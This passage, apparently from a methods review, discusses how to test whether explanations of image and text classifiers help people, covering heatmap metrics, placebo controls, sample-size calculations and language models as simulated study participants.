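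A small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers had similar results. The six who saw similar training images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0%. None of them worked without an explanation, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the heatmaps helped or hurt.

### Correlations across pictures

Nguyen and colleagues also compared users' accuracy with three automatic scores. All three measure how well a heatmap matches a hand-drawn box around the object, so they measure plausibility rather than the size of a sufficient region. *Pointing Game* checks whether the highest-weighted point falls inside the box, *intersection over union* measures how much the marked area and the box overlap, and the third score checks whether that overlap exceeds half.

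The study computed its correlations across 150 pictures per dataset instead of across a few methods, so it could detect much weaker relationships, with a correlation of about 0.16 being significant. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the three correlations were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.15. For the other three combinations of method and dataset, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

The positive results are probably real but weak. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because only about two people judged each picture with each explanation, and measuring accuracy this roughly pulls correlations towards zero.

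The analysis is also limited because the classifier had labelled all 150 pictures correctly. "Yes" was always the right answer, so accuracy is just the share of people who accepted the label. A heatmap that sits neatly on the object may make people more willing to accept any label shown with it. That would produce a positive correlation here, but it would also lead people to accept wrong labels. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether a score predicts good judgement or just agreement with the label.

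### When the outcome is a rating

In the study by Kares and colleagues, people's performance differed significantly between the three heatmap methods, and Grad-CAM helped them most. Their trust in the classifier and satisfaction with the heatmaps didn't differ significantly, so asking them how satisfied they were would not have shown which method helped most.

Some recent work still uses ratings as its only human evidence. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, AAAI-26) collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and several image classifiers. The annotators answered six questions, including whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand.

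The researchers then trained a program, the PASTA-score, to predict these ratings. For a heatmap, its inputs are the label and the picture with the heatmap laid over it. Because the program has no access to the classifier, its score can reflect only how an explanation looks, not whether it is faithful.

On pictures and methods that were not in the training data, the best versions' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with people's answers to the first two of those questions. On whether an explanation was easy to understand, the best version reached only 0.25. Of the six questions, that one is closest to what papers mean by a clear heatmap. Individual annotators agreed with the most common answer much better, at 0.72, so people share a judgement that the program mostly fails to predict.

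Kazmierczak and colleagues used the trained score to steer RISE, the method that hides random parts of a picture, towards heatmaps that people would rate highly. They noticed that the score tends to be higher for large heatmaps. When they followed the score alone, the heatmaps also began to mark parts that had nothing to do with the output. In one example, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. These are a few examples of ratings predicted by a program, and a large heatmap may simply cover more of the object. But they don't support the idea that people would rate the smallest sufficient region highest.

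Larger classifiers may make this worse. Across four sizes of CLIP, the ratings predicted by the PASTA-score fell as the model grew for heatmaps based on its internal activations, but not for heatmaps made by hiding parts of the picture. People did not rate these heatmaps, so the result depends on how well the PASTA-score predicts human ratings.

### Small changes in counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are also measured by size, usually as *sparsity*, the number of input features changed to get a different output. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* compared sparsity and six other automatic metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations. The explanations were for models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease.

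Across all 85 explanations, the *trust score* was the only metric that correlated significantly with the combined ratings, at 0.31. It measures whether the changed input lies closer to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The correlation for sparsity was below 0.1 in absolute value.

That average combines datasets with different results. For mushrooms, sparsity and several related metrics correlated negatively with ratings, some of them strongly. The paper interprets this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale where 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers didn't reverse it, a negative correlation means that people gave better ratings to explanations with more changes. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with ratings.

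With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. The researchers argue that this is enough because a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human judgement. That is a fair standard for a replacement, but a weaker metric could still be useful for discarding the worst explanations before a user study, and the experiment was too small to rule that out.

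Papers often report several metrics together to give a fuller picture, so the researchers also tested every combination of the seven. Most of the resulting models predicted ratings worse than guessing the average rating every time. The best model for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations used three metrics and accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, but some of that success is probably luck, because 127 combinations were tested on 25 explanations. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

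## What user testing would support a claim that an explanation is clear?

No automatic score has consistently predicted how well people do with an explanation, so a paper that calls its explanations clear needs evidence from people. The kind of evidence depends on the claim:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The explanations are compact | A minimal-region score |
| People can read them | A recognition test, in which people say what each region shows |
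| They help people understand the model | A prediction test on new inputs, compared with people who had no explanation |
| They help people do their work | A task study, in which the intended users do the real task with and without them |
| The score can replace user tests | Predictive validity, on methods and tasks that played no part in choosing the score |

Calling an explanation "clear" implies at least that people can read it, and many readers will take it to mean that the explanation helps them understand the model. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second. People may recognise a beagle's ear and still have no idea what the classifier will output for the next dog. They may also learn to predict a classifier without making better decisions.

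A task study has to measure the outcome that matters to the people using the explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) defines different measures for different purposes. If engineers use explanations to improve a model, the measure is the improved model's performance. If people use them to learn a skill, the measure is their score on a later test. If a person and a model decide together, the measure is the quality of the final decision.

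### An experiment on region size

Most of the user studies so far changed something besides the size of the region. An experiment could isolate size as follows:

1. Choose one classifier, one attribution method and a set of training pictures. Compute one heatmap per picture and keep its ranking of the parts fixed throughout.
2. Mark the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of each picture. Keep only pictures for which each of the four regions alone preserves the classifier's answer. Every region is then sufficient, and a minimal-region score favours the 5% version.
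3. Assign people at random to seven groups. Four groups each see one region size. A no-explanation group sees only the pictures and the classifier's answers, and a full-input group sees the heatmap's weights for the whole picture, without a cut-off. A placebo group sees regions of the same shapes and sizes in random positions.
4. Let everyone study the same pictures and answers. Outline the regions on the full picture, so that all groups see the same context.
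5. Remove the explanations and ask everyone to predict the classifier's answers for 30 new pictures. Include equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that simply naming the object scores 50%.
6. Before collecting any data, publish the main comparison, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the analysis.

Hiding the explanations during the test stops people from reading the answers off them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a deliberately useless explanation of a film review classifier. It highlights the first words of a review if the classifier's answer is "positive" and the next few words if it is "negative". Anyone who sees the highlights during the test can get every answer right without learning anything about the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues trained other language models to imitate the classifier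 and hid the highlights during the test. One of these imitators matched the classifier's answers 82.8% of the time after training with the useless highlights, compared with 91.5% after training without any highlights.

The placebo group is necessary because people can do better than chance with meaningless explanations. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 people saw charts of the features that two models used to predict Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. For a placebo group, the charts showed random numbers. On one version of the data, this group chose correctly 60.2% of the time. People with charts from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, chose correctly 69.5% of the time, which is almost 20 points better than guessing but only 9 points better than the placebo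 group.

Dinu and colleagues suggest that people given random charts may have picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. Choosing this way would have given the right answer for six of the ten examples.

Publishing the analysis plan in advance matters because seven groups form 21 pairs. If each pair is tested at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if the groups didn't differ.

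The table shows four invented sets of results. In each, the no-explanation and placebo groups predict 60% of the answers correctly.

| 5% region | 10% region | 20% region | 40% region | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 68% | 64% | 61% | Smaller regions help more, which favours minimality |
| 61% | 66% | 71% | 70% | People need more than the smallest region, which counts against minimality |
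| 70% | 70% | 69% | 70% | The explanations help, but their size makes little difference |
| 60% | 61% | 59% | 60% | The explanations don't help, so the experiment says little about size |

The third pattern would also count against using size as a measure of clarity, although smaller regions might still save time. Dinu and colleagues found something like this pattern when they varied the number of features in their charts from 1 to 19 and saw no evidence that it affected people's choices.

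If the full-input group did best, this would suggest that any cut-off removes something useful. If it did worse than the 5% group, having less to look at probably helped.

### How many people it would take

Suppose people predict 60% of the answers correctly with one region size and 70% with another. By convention, an experiment should use a 5% significance level and have 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

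n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The *intraclass correlation* measures how much more alike one person's results are than results from different people. If it is 0.05 and each person makes 30 judgements, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

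Each group then needs about 865 judgements, which 29 people can provide, so the seven groups need 203 people. Paying each person $5 would cost about $1,000 in total.

Other aims need more people, under the same assumptions:

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Tell 60% from 70% | 29 |
| The same, with a correction for three planned comparisons | 39 |
| Tell 60% from 65% | 120 |
| Show that a small region is less than 5 points worse than a large one, if both really give 70% | 85 |

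The last row applies to a paper that claims its smaller regions are just as useful as larger ones. To support this claim, the researchers have to choose the largest loss they would accept, here five points, and show that the true loss is probably smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will often miss a real difference.

A study of this size is practical. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 to 35 people per group in their comparison of heatmaps, and each person judged 30 pictures.

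Using enough different pictures is as important as recruiting enough people. In the Airbnb experiment, the examples differed in difficulty more than the participants differed in ability. If every group judges the same pictures, a hard picture lowers every group's scores. But a picture may be especially hard for people trained with 5% regions, and recruiting more people to judge the same 30 pictures won't average out that effect. Nguyen and colleagues drew each person's 30 pictures from a pool of about 450.

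### Why satisfaction isn't enough

Asking people whether the explanations were clear would be simpler. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether such answers distinguish real explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after answering. One group received only this feedback, while two groups also received a written explanation.

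For a person who should claim at 70, the placebo stated only that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The real explanation added that the person would live a long time, so it was worth waiting for larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

| Practice with | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| Real explanations | 2.52 years |
| Placebo explanations | 3.05 years |
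| No explanations | 2.87 years |

People who had practised with real explanations did significantly better than those who had practised with placebos. They also earned significantly more bonus money than the group without explanations, but their errors were not significantly smaller. Yet the real and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result only just met the criterion for equivalence (p = 0.048).

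Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. But participants saw their error after each test question and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so they may have been rating their own success. Researchers should therefore collect any ratings before participants learn how well they did.

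People can also rate one kind of explanation higher than another without performing better with it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), 286 people without special training answered questions about short stories with advice from a virtual assistant. Each group received one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants rated how understandable and usable the explanations were on a 30-item questionnaire. Explanations of how the story would have to change to get a different answer scored an average of 177 out of 210, while tables of probabilities scored 145. The groups didn't differ significantly in how accurately they answered the questions.

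The ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust in the assistant but only 0.15 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. With about 36 people per group and 14 questions each, Silva and colleagues could easily have missed differences in accuracy of less than ten points. Still, someone choosing an explanation by its ratings would have had little reason to expect more accurate answers.

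### Testing whether a score can replace users

To show that a score can replace user tests, researchers need user results for many attribution methods, because each method contributes only one point to the correlation. For a true correlation r, the number of methods needed for 80% power is about

3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This gives 29 methods for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. With 29 people per method, the studies would need 841 and 2,465 people.

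Noise in the measurements increases these numbers. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between methods. If the automatic score has a reliability of 0.8 and the user results have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as

0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Detecting a correlation of 0.7 takes about 14 methods, but detecting one of 0.44 takes about 38. Testing four times as many people per method would raise the reliability of the user results to 0.8 and reduce the number of methods needed from 38 to 23, but the study would need more than twice as many participants in total. Using 38 methods therefore takes fewer participants, though finding that many may be difficult. Slightly different settings of one method don't count as separate methods, and even the large benchmark behind the PASTA-score, which predicts people's ratings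 of heatmaps, covered only 20.

The score must also be tested on methods and tasks that were not used to choose it. If researchers try 20 independent scores that have no real relation to usefulness, there is a 64% chance that at least one will correlate significantly with the user results at the 5% level. Reporting that correlation from the same data would not be evidence that the score predicts usefulness. A second test on other methods and tasks would probably show that the correlation was due to chance.

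A significant correlation between a metric's scores and user results is not enough to justify replacing user testing with the metric. If scores and user results are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the more useful of two random methods will have the better score only two times out of three. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the less useful method will score better about one time in seven. That error rate might be acceptable for deciding which methods to test with people, but the score is weak support for a claim that one method is clearer than another.

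### Expert users

Most of these studies recruited lay people or students, so their results may not apply to a radiologist. An expert may recognise a small patch of an X-ray that means nothing to anyone else, so a recognition test has to recruit the people the explanation is meant for. Shymanski and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, but they say the question needs more research.

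Expert knowledge makes prediction tests harder to interpret. A radiologist can often predict an accurate classifier's output by diagnosing the patient. The test therefore needs many cases that the classifier gets wrong, and a comparison group of radiologists who don't see the explanations.

Experts are also hard to recruit, and having each one judge more cases only partly makes up for having few of them. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, one person's judgements are never worth more than 20 independent ones, however many cases that person reads. Telling 60% from 70% therefore takes at least 18 experts per group. With ten per group, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 13 points.

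A task study can reduce this problem by having each expert work on some cases with explanations and others without, and comparing the results. This works less well for a prediction test, because experts can't unlearn what they learned from the explanations when they work on the cases without them.

Studies with experts are possible, however. Kenny and colleagues describe one in which 70 healthcare professionals changed a model's training data using one of three explanation displays. The retrained models were most accurate when the display combined information about the data and the model. This is a good example of a task study because it measured how much the professionals improved the model.

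Lay people can sometimes replace experts if the task requires no special knowledge. An earlier study asked data scientists to look for faults in a model's training data, and 4 of 11 noticed that someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, gave online workers a simpler version, in which they practised with feedback and then judged whether each system had a fault. Workers who saw charts of SHAP values were right 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only charts of the model's predictions. This shows that the SHAP charts contained information lay people could learn to use, but not that data scientists would find the fault in their daily work.

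### Programs as simulated users

Chen and colleagues also propose a cheaper step before a user study. They train a program on the same information participants would receive, then test it on the kind of question participants would answer. If the program learns nothing from an explanation, people probably won't either.

In one test, people and programs saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and judged whether making it longer would raise the price. Some also saw importance scores for the two measurements, from LIME, SHAP or a GAM (a model that adds up each feature's separate effect). Twenty people in each group practised on 15 examples.

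| Importance scores from | Program, 16 training examples | Program, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| No scores shown | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |

The program correctly identified LIME as the only useful explanation. After 16 training examples, its ranking of the other three matched people's, but after 1,000 it was the reverse. The differences between those three groups of people weren't significant, so there may have been no real order. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely only on large differences between programs.

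The program was also far more accurate than people, even with very few examples. It measures whether an explanation contains useful information, not whether people can extract it. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), simulations of this kind can't yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases also affect human decisions.

This is a particular problem for minimal regions. Networks like those Carter and colleagues tested can classify scattered pixels that people can hardly read, so a simulated user of this kind might learn a lot from a region that would be uninformative to a person.

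Pruthi and colleagues have already run something close to the region-size experiment, using programs as the learners. Their imitators learned from film reviews in which an attribution method had highlighted the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the words. Without highlights, an imitator matched the original classifier 92.6% of the time. These were the results with one way of training on the highlights:

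| Attribution method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| LIME | 93.0% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

The choice of method mattered more than the length of the highlights. Attention weights were the most useful at every length. Shorter highlights were slightly better for two of the other methods, but not for attention weights. With a second way of training, attention weights worked best at 40%.

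Pruthi and colleagues also calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the attribution methods. LIME came first on both but was one of the least useful methods for the imitators. Across all their settings, the methods' rankings on these two scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with their rankings by usefulness to the imitators. LIME probably had an advantage on the scores because it learns from texts with words removed, and the scores are also calculated by removing words.

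When Pruthi and colleagues tried the task with 30 people, the results didn't match those of the programs. People who had studied random highlights predicted 75% of the classifier's answers, compared with 69% for attention weights and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was significant. With ten people per group and 20 test reviews each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so it neither confirms nor refutes the programs' ranking.

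### Language models as simulated users

Language models can read the instructions given to human participants and answer without special training. *ConSim* (2025) used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 in prediction tests of concept-based explanations. It presents the results as an approximation that could motivate studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

In November 2026, Kenny and colleagues published the broadest comparison with human results so far. They gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, adapted versions of five published user studies. The average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

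These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the true one half the time. The figure from another study, about advice to rejected loan applicants, measures agreement with people only indirectly. It shows that models were less willing to follow advice that demanded larger changes, as people had been.

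The remaining study had the highest average correlation, 0.76. It compared six kinds of explanation for film recommendations, but it measured how much people said they wanted to see the film. The average correlation was 0.57 in the study where healthcare professionals improved a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a correlation of −0.5 in that study.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a language model that simulates users should rank explanations correctly. Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, while the model scores 80% and 75%. The model's scores are 10 and 15 points too high, but it still ranks the explanations correctly because its errors differ by only 5 points, less than the 10-point gap between the human scores. If the human gap had been 3 points, the same errors would have reversed the order.

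Rankings are therefore most reliable when the explanations are very different. Ranking four sizes of region from the same heatmap is much harder. The models also received attributions as numbers in text, so the comparison doesn't show whether a language model can stand in for a person looking at a heatmap on a picture.

Running a language model more times doesn't fix this, because a model can be consistently wrong about people. About 100 responses per condition were already enough to recover 93% of the pairwise orderings in a model's full results.

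Other 2026 comparisons also give reasons for caution. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) replayed 12 published experiments with 10 language models. The simulated effect sizes showed only limited agreement with the human ones, and the agreement varied with how the researchers set up the simulated participants. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgements.

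Two kinds of simulated user can also rank explanations differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared language models that judged explanations directly with smaller models that learned from them, as Pruthi's imitators did. For attributions written as template sentences, the two rankings had a weak or negative correlation, so at most one of them can be a good prediction of how people would rank the same explanations.

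Language models may be more useful for testing the study's instructions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a way to pilot questions on simulated participants from different demographic groups, using the models' reasoning to check whether they understand the questions as intended. In a pilot of Chen and colleagues' furniture experiment, many people misunderstood the description of the importance scores and assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. The researchers discovered this from participants' accounts of how they had answered, and shortened the description before the main study.
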